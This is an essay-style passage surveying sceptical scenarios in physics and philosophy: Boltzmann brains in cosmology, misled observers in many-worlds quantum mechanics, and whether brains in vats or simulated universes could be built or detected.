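Others doubt that a finite system must behave like a box of gas. *Entropy and initial conditions in cosmology* replies to Dyson and colleagues that different laws govern the history of the universe and the recurrences, so universes with a different background temperature never arise. Albrecht (2014), in *Tuning, Ergodicity, Equilibrium and Cosmology*, argues that a universe in equilibrium could avoid Boltzmann brains if what astronomers observe is suitably related to the underlying microstates. *Holographic Theories of Inflation and Fluctuations* (2011) finds the argument from Boltzmann brains compelling only against Boltzmann's own proposal. One could change the laws for the very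 distant future in countless ways that would remove the brains without affecting anything anyone could ever observe. This is a fair point about what observation can test, but anyone who thinks the laws will stay the same still has to accept the brains.

Two other possibilities would avoid this problem. First, if space also has a possible state with exactly zero energy, the full theory has infinitely many independent states, and Boddy and colleagues' argument applies again. Second, the more recent *Toward a Phenomenologically Acceptable Quantum Cyclic Universe* (Carroll, Diachenko and Dulani, 2026) proposes a universe that has a finite number of states but repeats itself exactly.

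They suppose that all the differences between the energy levels of the universe are whole-number multiples of some tiny amount ω. The parts of the quantum state then behave like the hands of a clock on which every hand makes a whole number of turns each day. However different their speeds, all the hands are back where they started at the end of the day. The universe likewise returns to its starting point after a time

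T = 2π / ω

This can be much shorter than the usual recurrence time. The universe passes through only a small selection of its possible states, so the rule that dips in entropy have probability e^(−ΔS) no longer holds. Carroll and colleagues simulated a system with 111 independent states, divided into macrostates of 1, 10 and 100 states. Starting from the smallest macrostate, the system's entropy rose almost to the maximum and stayed there with small dips, then fell all the way back once in every cycle. They interpret the deep dip as the Big Bang.

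Boltzmann brains could still form between one Big Bang and the next. Ordinary observers outnumber them only if the period between Big Bangs is at most about e^(10⁶⁶), a limit that comes from the same estimate as universe A and universe B. Carroll and colleagues put the lower limit at about 10¹⁰ years. They consider a period in this range entirely reasonable, but ω could also be so small that the period is e^(10¹²²), which is far too long. They also say they have no idea why the energy levels should line up or why the universe should start with such low entropy.

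### Ending the vacuum in time

A constant vacuum energy might also not last. If space has a state with lower energy, small bubbles of that state could form by chance and grow at nearly the speed of light. Life could not survive inside them, and if the new state had zero or negative energy, Boltzmann brains would not form there either.

The bubbles have to form quickly, though, because the space between them keeps expanding. Let κ be the average number that form in a region the size of the horizon in the time space takes to expand by a factor of e, which is about 2.7. Each such expansion multiplies the volume of a region by e³, while the bubbles reduce what is left of the old vacuum by a factor of e^κ. After λ expansions, the remaining volume is proportional to

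e^((3 − κ)λ)

Unless κ is more than 3, the old vacuum grows without limit and has room for any number of brains. To prevent this, it must decay within about 20 billion years, according to an estimate by Don Page. Even if roughly one bubble formed per horizon volume over the present age of the universe, Carroll puts the chance of one reaching the Earth within a century at about one in a hundred million.

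Boddy and Carroll asked whether the Higgs field, which gives elementary particles their mass, could cause such a decay without any new physics. The answer depends mainly on the masses of the Higgs boson and the top quark. The decay would be fast enough if the top quark had a mass of about 178 GeV, a unit of mass in particle physics. The best combined measurement in 2013 was 173.2 GeV, with an uncertainty of 0.9. Another method gave 176.7 GeV but was much less precise. Carroll said at the time that he would bet the lower value was close to correct.

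With the lower mass, the vacuum probably decays, but too slowly to stop its volume from growing. Boltzmann brains are then in the majority by most methods of comparing infinite numbers of observers. One exception counts only what lies within reach of a single path through space and time. If the bubbles collapse, that path ends inside one, so the vacuum only has to decay before a brain forms nearby, which is a very easy condition to meet. But Carroll was not sure there was any reason to prefer this method except that it gives an acceptable answer.

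### If dark energy is not constant

All of this assumes that dark energy, which drives the acceleration, will stay the same. Carroll and colleagues call this "plausible but not certain". In 2025 the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy has been weakening, but the evidence was not strong enough for physicists to call it a discovery. Dark energy might still level off above zero, which would leave a horizon with a temperature. If it falls to zero, the warmth that was supposed to produce Boltzmann brains will disappear.

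Shimon (2025), in *Disentangling the Cosmic/Comoving Duality*, argues that fading dark energy would not remove the problem. Quantum uncertainty would still allow brains to appear briefly in cold, empty space, and in an endless future these "freak observers" would outnumber ordinary ones. This holds only if a vacuum fluctuation can be an event in which a brain thinks, which Boddy and colleagues deny. If they are right, fading dark energy would be enough.

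Shimon's own solution is to describe space as static, with particles getting heavier and objects shrinking, instead of describing space as expanding. Shimon calculates that ordinary observers are in the majority on this description, because heavier brains are much less likely to form by chance. But Shimon also says that no experiment could tell the two descriptions apart. If they describe the same events, they should agree about how many brains there are, just as measuring a room in feet instead of metres doesn't change how many people are in it. Their disagreement is a reason to suspect a mistake in one of the counts, rather than a reason to prefer the description that puts ordinary observers in the majority.

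## Check quantum theories in which the observer's own records mislead

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, some observers carry out real experiments, write down the results honestly and remember them correctly, yet still have records that support the wrong laws of physics. They are deceived without the false surroundings of a brain in a vat or the false past of a Boltzmann brain. Some physicists use the same interpretation to argue that nothing fluctuates in empty de Sitter space.

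### Superposition, measurement and the Born rule

When physicists measure a particle's spin along some axis, the result is always "up" or "down". Before the measurement the particle may be in a superposition, which is a combination of the two:

a|up⟩ + b|down⟩

According to the Born rule, the probability of "up" is |a|² and the probability of "down" is |b|². In the textbook theory, measurement makes the superposition collapse at random into one of its two terms. But instruments and people consist of particles too, and the equation that governs particles contains no collapse. For an observer J who measures the spin, that equation leads to

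a|J records "up"⟩|up⟩ + b|J records "down"⟩|down⟩

In the 1950s Hugh Everett proposed keeping this state and dropping the collapse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everettian Quantum Mechanics*, he wanted to show that a typical observer's records would still match the Born rule's statistics. In the modern many-worlds version, contact with the environment quickly stops the two terms from interfering (decoherence). Each term then behaves like an ordinary world, or branch, with its own J. Both results occur, and |a|² and |b|² become the weights of the branches.

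### A hundred measurements

Suppose J measures 100 particles, and the Born probability of "up" is 0.9 each time. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of results, or about 10³⁰, and every one of them occurs on some branch. A sequence with k "ups" has the weight

0.9ᵏ × 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ

| Number of "ups" | Share of the 2¹⁰⁰ sequences | Total Born weight |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 60 | 96% | 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 85 to 95 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 94% |

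The single sequence of 100 "ups" has about nine billion times the weight of all the sequences in the first row together.

The copies of J in the first row will conclude that "up" has a probability of about one half, which is badly wrong although they have reasoned well. Checking the equipment won't help, because it works. Knowing the weight of their own branch would correct them, but they can't observe it. These copies can at least form a coherent theory. Emily Adlam, a philosopher of physics, points out that on most branches with the wrong frequencies, observers couldn't form one at all.

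Misled observers are therefore the overwhelming majority if one counts every sequence equally, but a negligible minority if one weights them. How long the deception lasts also depends on this choice. If a misled J makes another 1,000 measurements, nearly all the weight will go to successors who see about 900 "ups", but most of the sequences contain about 500.

Everett's claim about typical observers holds only if weight determines what is typical. *Everett's Multiverse and the World as Wavefunction* (2019) reports Jeffrey Barrett's suggestion that Neill Graham proposed a different branching structure because he was dissatisfied with Everett's appeal to typicality.

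Many-worlds theorists such as David Wallace deny that there is a definite number of branches, because decoherence happens gradually and has no sharp boundaries. The figure of 2¹⁰⁰ counts sequences of results, and a finer description would change it. Suppose a lamp beside the detector flickers in one of nine equally weighted ways after each "up" and stays steady after each "down". Each measurement now produces ten branches, nine of which contain an "up", so counting branches agrees with the Born rule. The weight of "up" is still 0.9, with or without the lamp. This is a good reason not to set credences by counting branches, but it doesn't yet show that a branch's weight should determine anyone's credence.

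### Whether a result that was bound to occur can be evidence

Most of the evidence for quantum mechanics is that observed frequencies match the Born probabilities. When each measurement has only one outcome, this match supports the theory because it was likely if the theory is true and unlikely otherwise. In the many-worlds theory, the match was certain to occur on some branches and to fail on others. Huw Price's *Probability in the Everett World* raises the concern that someone who takes every branch into account has the same total evidence whatever the branches' weights are.

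Adlam (2015), in *The Problem of Confirmation in the Everett Interpretation*, turns this worry into an argument.

1. If the many-worlds theory is true, I learn only a self-locating fact when I see a result, namely which branch I am on.
2. Learning only self-locating facts never makes it rational to change my credences about what the universe is like.
3. So either the many-worlds theory is false, or it is not rational for me to change those credences when I see a result.
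4. So no result can make it rational to raise my credence in the many-worlds theory over another theory that allows the same result.

Adlam supports premise 1 by comparing branching with duplication. If a machine copies me and puts the two people in different places, neither learns anything new about the universe by finding out where they are. They would learn something new only if a non-physical self had gone into one body and left the other without consciousness, and few many-worlds theorists would accept that.

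Premise 2 is called the Relevance-Limiting Thesis. Adlam defends it by showing what can go wrong without it. One rival rule gives each copy of an observer the full credence of the universe it lives in, then rescales the credences so that they add up to 1. Suppose I give a probability of one in a million to the hypothesis that something doubles the number of copies of my brain every minute. After 20 minutes there would be about a million copies, and the rule would raise my credence in the hypothesis to 51%. After 40 minutes I would be almost certain of it, although I had observed nothing unusual.

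Adlam believes that a rule based on branch weights has the same fault. This seems doubtful. When a branch splits, the weights of the new branches add up to the weight of the old one, so the total credence in the theory need not grow.

The thesis also excludes evidence that most people would accept. Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and then creates ten people, each alone in a room. If the coin lands heads, nine rooms are green and one is red; if tails, one is green and nine are red. A person who wakes in a green room has learned only which room they are in, since someone was going to wake in a green room either way. According to the thesis, their credence in heads should stay at one half, but waking in a green room is surely evidence for heads. In a universe that lasts long enough for chance to produce every possible experience, the thesis would make almost all of astronomy irrelevant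 to cosmology.

The last step is also open to question. Someone undecided between one world and many does not know whether a result is merely self-locating information. Adlam acknowledges this and treats it as part of the predicament, but it means premise 2 does not clearly apply to people trying to choose between the theories.

Even if the argument succeeds, some evidence can still count for or against the theory. A result with zero weight occurs on no branch, so seeing one would refute the theory. The theory can also gain support relative to a rival that forbids what we have seen. But the argument removes the statistical support, which is most of the support the theory has.

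### Updating in a branching world

Greaves, in *On the Everettian epistemic problem*, looks for a rule that lets frequencies count as evidence. The obvious rule assigns each result a probability of 1 under a many-worlds theory, since the theory makes every result certain to occur. This rule fails in the opposite way to Adlam's. Suppose I divide my credence equally between a one-world theory that gives "up" a 0.9 chance and a many-worlds theory that gives "up" a weight of 0.9. Seeing "up" then raises my credence in many worlds to 53%, and seeing "down" raises it to 91%. No theory should gain from every possible result, and Greaves rejects the rule.

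Greaves proposes using the weight of a result wherever one would normally use its chance, and justifies this with decision theory. People who know they are about to branch may have nothing to be uncertain about, but they can care more about some of their successors than others. David Deutsch and Wallace argue that a rational person will care about each successor in proportion to its weight. Greaves argues that if this is right, the usual reasons for updating beliefs on evidence also support updating by weight.

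Frequencies then work as they do in any other theory. To compare a weight of 0.9 with a weight of 0.5 after 90 "ups" in 100 measurements, one calculates

(0.9 / 0.5)⁹⁰ × (0.1 / 0.5)¹⁰ ≈ 10¹⁶

The evidence favours 0.9 by about ten thousand trillion to one. *Everett and evidence* (Greaves and Myrvold, 2008) defends a general account of this kind that does not presuppose that any branching theory is true. On this account, statistics can confirm a branching theory the same way they confirm a theory of chance.

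In *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics* (2014), Charles Sebens and Sean Carroll argue that an observer has ordinary uncertainty after the measurement but before looking at the result, because the observer is already on one branch and doesn't know which. They hold that the observer's credences then are enough to test theories in the familiar way. They also discuss the worry that, on looking, the observer learns only their own location, so their proposal also requires rejecting premise 2.

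### Misled observers who follow the rule

In *One world versus many* (2009), Adrian Kent tests Greaves and Myrvold's account on a simple multiverse. There are two possible results, every sequence of them occurs, and the branches have no weights. Inhabitants who follow the account will take the frequencies they see to be the weights. Those who see 90% "ups" become confident that the weight of "up" is 0.9, while others become just as confident that it is 0.5 or 0.2. They all know that the frequencies differ in other branches, but they conclude that those branches are unimportant. All of them wrongly think that the evidence has confirmed their theory.

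Kent's example shows that the method can't reveal whether branches have weights. It may still be a good way to estimate the weights if they exist, just as counting heads is a good way to estimate a coin's bias. The many-worlds theorist therefore needs another reason to think weight matters to belief.

Some many-worlds theorists reply that nobody has explained why chance should guide belief either. Even in a single world, an experimenter could be unlucky enough to see 50 "ups" in 100, so everyone has to assume they have not been that unlucky. Adlam answers that "chance" means, in part, that anyone who knows the chance of an event should have the same credence in it. A branch weight is a physical quantity with its own role in the theory, so connecting it with credence requires an argument. This is a real difference, although Adlam grants that most theories of chance do not explain what feature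 of the world plays the role of chance.

Dawid and Thébault (2014), in *Against the empirical viability of the Deutsch–Wallace–Everett approach to quantum mechanics*, object to deriving the connection from rationality alone, as Deutsch and Wallace do. Suppose a radioactive isotope consistently decayed at a rate that contradicted the Born rule. Believers in the Deutsch–Wallace argument would have no reason to give up their theory, since it implies that such sequences occur on some branches, and they would have to keep betting on the Born probabilities. Anyone else would bet on the observed rate. The believers would be right if they were on a branch where the records are misleading, but nobody on such a branch can tell that they are.

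Dawid and Thébault accept that such data could refute Greaves and Myrvold's version. They object that the version adds a rule about weights without explaining it, when the main attraction of the many-worlds theory was that it added nothing to the equations.

If the many-worlds theory is true, branches where observers are misled by their records are therefore certain to exist. Someone who believes the theory can rule out being on one in practice, with a probability of error like the 3 × 10⁻¹⁵ in the example, but only if they accept that their credence in being on a branch should match its weight.

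Adlam argues separately that, because every sequence of results occurs, the weights aren't responsible for our having seen one sequence instead of another, just as Churchill wasn't responsible for the shape of the trail left by Putnam's ant. Our concept of a branch weight would then fail to refer to anything, even on branches where the frequencies are right. This argument requires more than Putnam's causal condition, because it requires the weights to explain why we formed this concept instead of a different one. If it succeeds, the inhabitants of a many-worlds universe can't have true beliefs about its weights, but we could still be living in such a universe.

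### An observer who got no definite result

The misled J at least has a definite record, but J lacks even that in the bare theory, which the philosopher David Albert proposed in 1992 as a way of understanding Everett's work.

The bare theory drops the collapse but keeps the textbook rule about when a system has a property. Quantum mechanics represents a yes-or-no property by an operator, which turns one state into another. A system definitely has the property if the operator leaves its state unchanged, and definitely lacks it if the operator reduces its state to zero. Otherwise, there is no definite fact about whether the system has the property.

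Write U for the state in which J has recorded "up" and D for the state in which J has recorded "down". After the measurement, the state is E = aU + bD. Let P represent the property of having recorded "up", so that PU = U and PD = 0. Then

PE = aU

This is neither E nor zero, so J has not definitely recorded "up". The same reasoning applies to "down". Now let Q represent the property of reporting "I got a definite result, either up or down". J would make this report in either case, so QU = U and QD = D, and therefore

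QE = aU + bD = E

J definitely reports getting a definite result, although there wasn't one. J isn't lying, and nothing has tampered with J's brain. In *On the nature of experience in the bare theory*, Barrett (1997) describes the idea as an attempt to explain an observer's beliefs as the result of an illusion that the theory itself predicts. Barrett later wrote that it makes stories about demons and vats "look like wildly optimistic appraisals of our epistemic situation".

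The illusion is also fragile, because J makes the report only if J is definitely there and someone has definitely asked the question. Without collapses, those facts would normally become indefinite too, and the theory would then not even explain why J seems to have got a result.

Barrett's main charge against theories of this kind is empirical incoherence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Everett's Relative-State Formulation of Quantum Mechanics* (1998) defines an empirically incoherent theory as one that might be true but that nobody could ever have good empirical grounds for accepting. People believe quantum mechanics because of laboratory records. If the bare theory is true, those records mostly have no definite content, so they can't be a reason to believe it. Cosmologists bring a similar charge, cognitive instability, against theories that predict that most observers are Boltzmann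 brains. Neither charge shows that a theory is false.

Wallace offers a more direct solution in *The Quantum Measurement Problem* (2007). He argues that the rule about properties plays no part in modern physics and leaves out legitimate facts about a quantum state. For instance, it is either true or false that a state's average energy exceeds 100 joules, but no operator of the required kind represents that property. Without the rule, we need not say that J has no definite record. We can say instead that E contains two observers, each with a definite record.

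This removes the bare theory's deception and brings back the misled branches. It also relies on functionalism, the view that anything with the right pattern of behaviour is a real observer, even if it is only one part of a larger quantum state. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) note in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that this view of what exists is still philosophically controversial.

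### If structure alone made an observer

Stoica (2025) argues in *What makes you an observer?* that views of this sort lead to a much wider deception. Stoica criticizes the assumption that the physical world consists only of relations and laws, so that anything with the same structure as an observer is an observer.

In quantum mechanics a single vector represents the state of the whole universe, and operators represent quantities such as position. Let H be the operator for energy, which determines how the vector changes. Choose a transformation S that leaves H as it was, and replace every position operator x with

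x′ = S x S†

The new operators have the same relations to one another and to H as the old ones, but the same vector may now describe a different world. For example, if S is the change the universe undergoes in a century, then today's vector, described with x′, looks like the universe of a hundred years ago. If only relations matter, nothing makes x, rather than x′, the true position.

Stoica argues that some of these transformations preserve the pattern of an observer's brain while changing what surrounds it. A brain may remember a red apple on the kitchen table when the apple there is green or there is no apple. For every structure with accurate memories there would be infinitely many with inaccurate ones, much like Boltzmann brains. An orderly beginning to the universe would not eliminate them, because our own universe had one and the argument still applies to it. If all the transformations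 were weighted equally, a brain's memories would carry no information about its surroundings.

Since we do know about our surroundings, Stoica concludes that structure is not enough for consciousness, and that something in the intrinsic nature of matter must make only a few of these structures conscious. This conclusion requires giving up functionalism and the view that minds are computations. If Stoica is right, a perfect simulation of a person need not be conscious, so many supposed simulated people might not be observers.

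The argument can be challenged in several places. Stoica says only that there "seems" to be plenty of freedom to change the surroundings while leaving the observer unchanged. Light from the apple reaches the eye, so a suitable transformation must preserve every interaction between the two, which is a severe restriction. The claim that most such structures are misled also depends on averaging evenly over the transformations. People a hundred years ago were mostly right about their surroundings, so a new description need not contain misled observers. The choice of an even average needs to be justified, just as counting branches equally does.

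A structuralist could also reply as Chalmers does to Newman's objection, by requiring that the quantities that define a world be reasonably natural. Stoica would answer that any such requirement either applies equally to x′ or brings in something beyond structure. That may be correct, but accepting that some quantities are more natural than others is a much smaller concession than accepting that matter has an inner nature that produces consciousness. Stoica's argument also has as a premise that we know about the world around us, so although it can show a structuralist what that knowledge requires, it gives a sceptic no reason to think we have it.

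## Ask whether anyone could build the deception, and whether it would show

Boltzmann brains and observers in misleading branches can exist without anyone making them, but a vat or a simulation needs a builder. The builder has to find the materials and energy and keep the victim from noticing mistakes. If we can show that a builder would fail, we can rule the scenario out, but only in practice, and only if what we know about engineering also holds in the builder's world.

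### Signals for a brain that explores

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), the philosopher Daniel Dennett imagined scientists who try to convince a brain in a vat that it is lying on a beach. As long as the victim lies still, they can play it a recording of warm sand and surf. But if the victim decides to wiggle a finger in the sand, they have to supply the feel of the grains and the sight of the finger without a noticeable delay, and both must match the movement and each other. Dennett thought that no computer could work out the right signals in time. The scientists could not prepare them all in advance either, because the number of possibilities grows too fast, a problem he called combinatorial explosion.

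Suppose the victim can choose among ten noticeably different movements each second. After one minute there are 10⁶⁰ possible sequences, while the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms on which to record the responses. This rules out a deception that relies on a library of recordings. It doesn't rule out a running simulation, because a computer that works out its responses as it goes, as video games already do, only has to follow the one sequence the victim chooses.

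Dennett's remaining claim is about speed. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, estimates that human senses take in at most about 10⁸ bits per second, roughly what a home internet connection can carry, so the quantity of signal is manageable. It is much harder to find out which pattern of nerve impulses feels like damp sand to a particular brain and to deliver it to the right fibres among millions, and nobody knows how to do that today. Dennett accepted that the vat might be possible in principle but argued that nobody could actually build one.

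He also noticed that people who hallucinate are often strangely passive and do little to test what they see. A deceiver could exploit this by dulling the victim's curiosity instead of making the simulated sand more convincing.

### A vat that works may be a body

The vat also has to keep the brain alive. In *Embodiment or Envatment?* (2010), Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson examine what building such a vat would require. The blood supply has to follow the brain's activity from moment to moment, and hormones and temperature have to stay within narrow limits. Because the brain is active even without input, the equipment must also respond to what the brain is already doing. They conclude that a vat that did all this would be a substitute body, and that its occupant would therefore be embodied.

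This makes the vat harder to build, but having a body does not guarantee true beliefs. The occupant might still believe that it has legs and lives in Norway when its body is a set of pumps in a basement. The argument is a better reason to doubt that a brain alone is enough for consciousness than to doubt that someone could deceive the occupant.

Laboratories have built only fragments of such a system. In 2019 Nenad Sestan's team at Yale pumped a blood substitute through the brains of pigs that had been dead for four hours. This restored circulation and some activity in the cells, but the team saw no sign of the coordinated electrical activity that accompanies consciousness.

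The nearest thing to false surroundings is an experiment that Brett Kagan and colleagues published in 2022. They grew a layer of human or mouse neurons on a chip covered with electrodes and connected it to a simplified version of the video game Pong. The electrodes indicated the ball's position by where and how rapidly they stimulated the cells, and activity in other regions of the chip moved the paddle up or down. The cells received a brief, regular stimulus after a hit and several seconds of random stimulation after a miss. Within about five minutes the cultures began to keep the ball in play for longer, while cultures without this feedback did not improve. Kagan and colleagues called the cultures sentient, meaning they responded adaptively to sensory input, but other neuroscientists objected to the word.

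The culture is not a deceived observer, although the arrangement resembles a tiny vat. A system can be wrong about its surroundings only if it takes them to be a certain way, and nothing suggests that the culture has experiences or concludes that there is a ball. Its cells responded to real stimulation by changing their activity.

### Whether brain science could exclude the vat

Brain science might one day show that nobody can feed a brain a convincing false life. A sceptic will reply that everything we know about brains came to us through the same signals that might be false. McCabe, in *Universe creation on a computer*, answers that whether this objection works depends on how closely the false world resembles the real one.

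If a scientist kidnapped someone last night and placed them in an illusion, the victim would still remember the real world. To avoid suspicion, the scientist would have to copy that world exactly, including how brains work. Whatever the victim learned about brains inside the illusion would then be true of real brains too. If the victim learned that such a deception was impossible, it would follow that nobody was carrying it out.

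The argument fails if the false world can differ from the real one. The deceiver may have fed the victim illusions from birth, or replaced the victim's memories. Research inside the illusion would then reveal nothing about real brains, and vats might be impossible only in the false world. McCabe accepts that these scenarios are harder to rule out.

Even in the kidnapping case, the deceiver could falsify the results that would expose the vat, as in Thorpe and Wright's example. McCabe's argument does show that nobody can copy our world faithfully while doing something that our world's brain science rules out, but so far brain science hasn't ruled out deceiving a brain in a vat.

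### The cost of minds and what they look at

A simulation needs no pumps or electrodes, because the brain is part of the program. Bostrom gives two estimates of the computing power this takes. Scaling up from a well-understood piece of the retina suggests that a human brain performs about 10¹⁴ operations per second, while counting synapses and how often they fire gives 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁷. If 100 billion people have lived for an average of 50 years, they have had about 1.6 × 10²⁰ seconds of life between them, so simulating them all would take

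1.6 × 10²⁰ × (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷) ≈ 10³⁴ to 10³⁷ operations

Bostrom's own rough figure for the operations needed to simulate all of human mental history is ten times lower, 10³³ to 10³⁶, but the difference hardly matters. He cites an estimate that a computer with the mass of a large planet could perform 10⁴² operations per second, using designs whose principles engineers already understand. Even at the earlier, higher figure, it could simulate all of that history in less than 20 millionths of a second.

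These numbers leave out the world the people live in. Bostrom thinks simulating it would add little, because the program only has to supply what somebody observes. It can omit the fine structure of the Earth's interior, store distant stars in a compressed form, and fill in the view through an electron microscope when someone looks. Computers are an exception because people rely on their unseen steps coming out right, so the program may have to track every logic element.

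This is the least secure part of the estimate. Two chemists who do the same experiment ten years apart should get the same result, and the program may have to calculate the chemistry to produce it. Zohar Ringel and Dmitry Kovrizhin argued in 2017 that ordinary computers can't simulate certain quantum systems efficiently, and some newspapers reported this as proof that we are not in a simulation. Bostrom (2025) replies in *The Simulation Argument FAQ* that simulators could use quantum computers, or have a superintelligent AI invent plausible results and repair any inconsistencies. Inventing results saves work only where people can't tell a plausible result from the correct one, and much of modern technology depends on telling them apart.

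The estimate also assumes that a program that copies a brain in enough detail would be conscious. Godfrey-Smith (2023) doubts that experience like ours could exist in a variety of non-biological forms, and McCabe argues that nobody could be embedded in a digital simulation, because simulating a thing on a computer does not produce that thing. If either is right, the planet-sized computer would contain nobody to deceive, though brains in vats would remain possible.

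### The cost of all the physics

Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, estimates what it would take to simulate the physics as well. The calculation starts from a limit on how much information a region of radius R and energy E can hold, in bits:

I = 2πER / (ħc ln 2)

Here c is the speed of light and ħ is the constant that sets the scale of quantum effects. Erasing one bit takes at least kT ln 2 of energy, where T is the temperature at which the computer gives off its heat. Vazza sets T at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the microwave background, and multiplies the energy per bit by the number of bits.

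| What the computer simulates | Smallest detail | Information | Minimum energy to store it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observable universe | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 3.5 × 10¹²⁴ bits | 9 × 10¹⁰¹ joules |
| The Earth in full detail | 1.6 × 10⁻³⁵ metres | 10⁷⁵ bits | 3 × 10⁵² joules |
| The Earth in coarse detail | 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres | 1.7 × 10⁵¹ bits | 4 × 10²⁸ joules |

The smallest detail in the first two rows is the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect ordinary ideas about space to stop applying. Storing the observable universe at this resolution would take about 3 × 10³⁰ times the energy the universe contains. Storing the Earth would take about as much energy as converting a cluster of several hundred thousand stars entirely into energy, and the computer would have to use roughly the same amount again at every step.

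For the coarse simulation of the Earth, Vazza asks how fine the resolution has to be to agree with experiments. Neutrinos can pass through the planet, and physicists have detected some with energies of about 10¹⁷ electronvolts, which corresponds to a wavelength of 1.2 × 10⁻²³ metres. Storing the Earth at this resolution would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.

The obstacle is speed. If each step lasts as long as light takes to cross the smallest detail, one simulated second takes about 2 × 10³¹ steps. Vazza gives the work to a black hole about a nanometre in radius, since nothing denser could do it faster. One simulated second would then take between 4 × 10¹³ and 3 × 10¹⁵ seconds, depending on the black hole's temperature, or between about 1.3 million and 100 million years. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the lower figure, apparently a slip.)

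The inhabitants would not notice the delay, because their clocks and thoughts would slow down with everything else. But even at the faster rate, a simulated century would take about 300,000 times the present age of the universe. Vazza also tries much longer time steps of 10⁻²⁰ seconds, about the shortest interval anyone has measured directly. The simulation would then run at worst about ten thousand times slower than real time, so a simulated century would take roughly a million years. However, it would need as much power as a quasar or a collision between clusters of galaxies.

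Nearly all of these resources would go to simulating physics that nobody is looking at. At one operation per bit per step, simulating one second of the coarse Earth takes about 4 × 10⁸² operations, more than 10⁴⁵ times as many as simulating all of human mental history. The formula also gives the most information that a region could hold, which may be far more than a simulation needs. For the Earth in full detail, it allows about 7 × 10²⁴ bits for every atom. Vazza accepts that a system's behaviour may take fewer bits to describe, but thinks it implausible that this would reduce the totals by several orders of magnitude.

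Bostrom answers that critics who assume a comprehensive simulation have missed the point. In 2003 he had already called it infeasible to simulate the whole universe at the quantum level. Edge and Brown (2026) replied to Vazza's calculation in a commentary in the journal that had published it, *Frontiers in Physics*. Simulism's *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, an article based on the commentary, sets out their case. Simulators have to give people coherent experiences, which doesn't require simulating the Earth's unobserved interior, and the world containing the computer need not share our physics.

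Vazza had allowed for different physics. He generated a million imaginary universes with random values for constants such as the speed of light and the strength of gravity, and found some in which a computer with a modest power supply could run the coarse Earth in real time. He compared us to conscious characters in the video game *Pac-Man*, who could not discover from inside their maze that the world outside has gravity and a third dimension. In a social media post, Vazza (2026) stood by the result and said he had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test.

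The two sides therefore disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Vazza has a strong case that nobody in a universe like ours could simulate the Earth down to its neutrinos. That case does not cover a program that simulates only people and what they observe, or a computer that runs under other physical laws. But anyone who appeals to other laws cannot rely on the estimate Bostrom cites for a planet-sized computer, because that estimate assumes designs that work under our laws.

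### Whether logic forbids a simulated universe

A computer in a universe with different laws would still have to follow an algorithm. In *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025) argue that this alone rules out a simulated universe.

1. A complete theory of physics that a computer could follow would be a consistent set of axioms that can express arithmetic.
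2. Kurt Gödel proved that any such set of axioms leaves some true statements unprovable.
3. Some of these statements describe physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a black hole.
4. So physical reality contains something that no algorithm can reproduce.
5. Every simulation is an algorithm, so the universe is not a simulation.

Step 4 does not follow. Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, points out that a computer can carry out rules without being able to prove everything about their consequences. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, played on a grid of squares. A live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. No algorithm can determine, for every starting pattern, whether the pattern will ever settle down. Any laptop can still run the game, because working out the next step only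 requires counting neighbours.

A simulation would be impossible only if working out each moment from the last meant solving an undecidable problem, and Redden sees no evidence that it does. Faizal and colleagues cite undecidable questions in physics, such as whether a quantum system has a gap between its lowest energy and the next. But the proof that this question is undecidable concerns idealised materials of unlimited size, and it shows only that no single method gives the answer for all of them. A simulator only has to calculate how a finite sample behaves.

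Faizal and colleagues also rely on John Lucas and Roger Penrose's argument that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no algorithm can prove. Critics usually reply that we can know Gödel's unprovable statement is true only if we know the axioms are consistent, and for complicated axioms we don't. Khan (2026), in *Discussion on the Faizal–Krauss–Shabir–Marino Argument about the Theory of Everything*, supports the argument but suggests treating non-algorithmic understanding as part of nature, independent of human minds. That avoids the dispute about mathematicians but leaves the claim about nature without evidence. *The Meta-Theory of Everything and the Retreat into Mysticism* (Against Professional Philosophy, 2026) objects that anyone who appeals to such understanding has stopped doing physics.

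Penrose and Stuart Hameroff think that uncomputable physics affects our neurons and causes consciousness. Aaronson, in *On whether we're living in a simulation*, does not believe them. He adds that even if our physics were uncomputable, a world with equally uncomputable physics might be able to simulate ours.

A deceiver also doesn't need to reproduce every physical truth. If thought required uncomputable processes in the brain, no ordinary computer could run a simulated person. If thought doesn't require them, a program could leave out the exact states of black holes without anyone noticing. Neither possibility affects the brain in a vat, because it has real neurons.

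### Looking for a grid in cosmic rays

If simulators take shortcuts, the shortcuts may leave traces. In *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation* (2012), Beane, Davoudi and Savage work out what one such trace would look like. Physicists who simulate the force that holds atomic nuclei together replace continuous space and time with a grid of points. Beane and colleagues suppose that the simulators of our universe do the same, using a cubic grid with spacing b and the simplest version of the method.

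A grid can't represent waves much shorter than its spacing, so no particle can have much more energy than about 1/b, in units where ħ and c equal 1. The grid also makes a particle's energy depend on its direction. In continuous space, a massless particle with momentum k has energy E = k whichever way it travels. On the grid, a particle such as a photon obeys

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

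where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the parts of its momentum along the three axes. A photon with momentum 1/b has an energy of about 0.925/b if it travels along an axis, and about 0.950/b if it travels along the diagonal of a cube. At a hundredth of that momentum, the two directions differ by only about three parts in a million. The test therefore needs the most energetic particles available.

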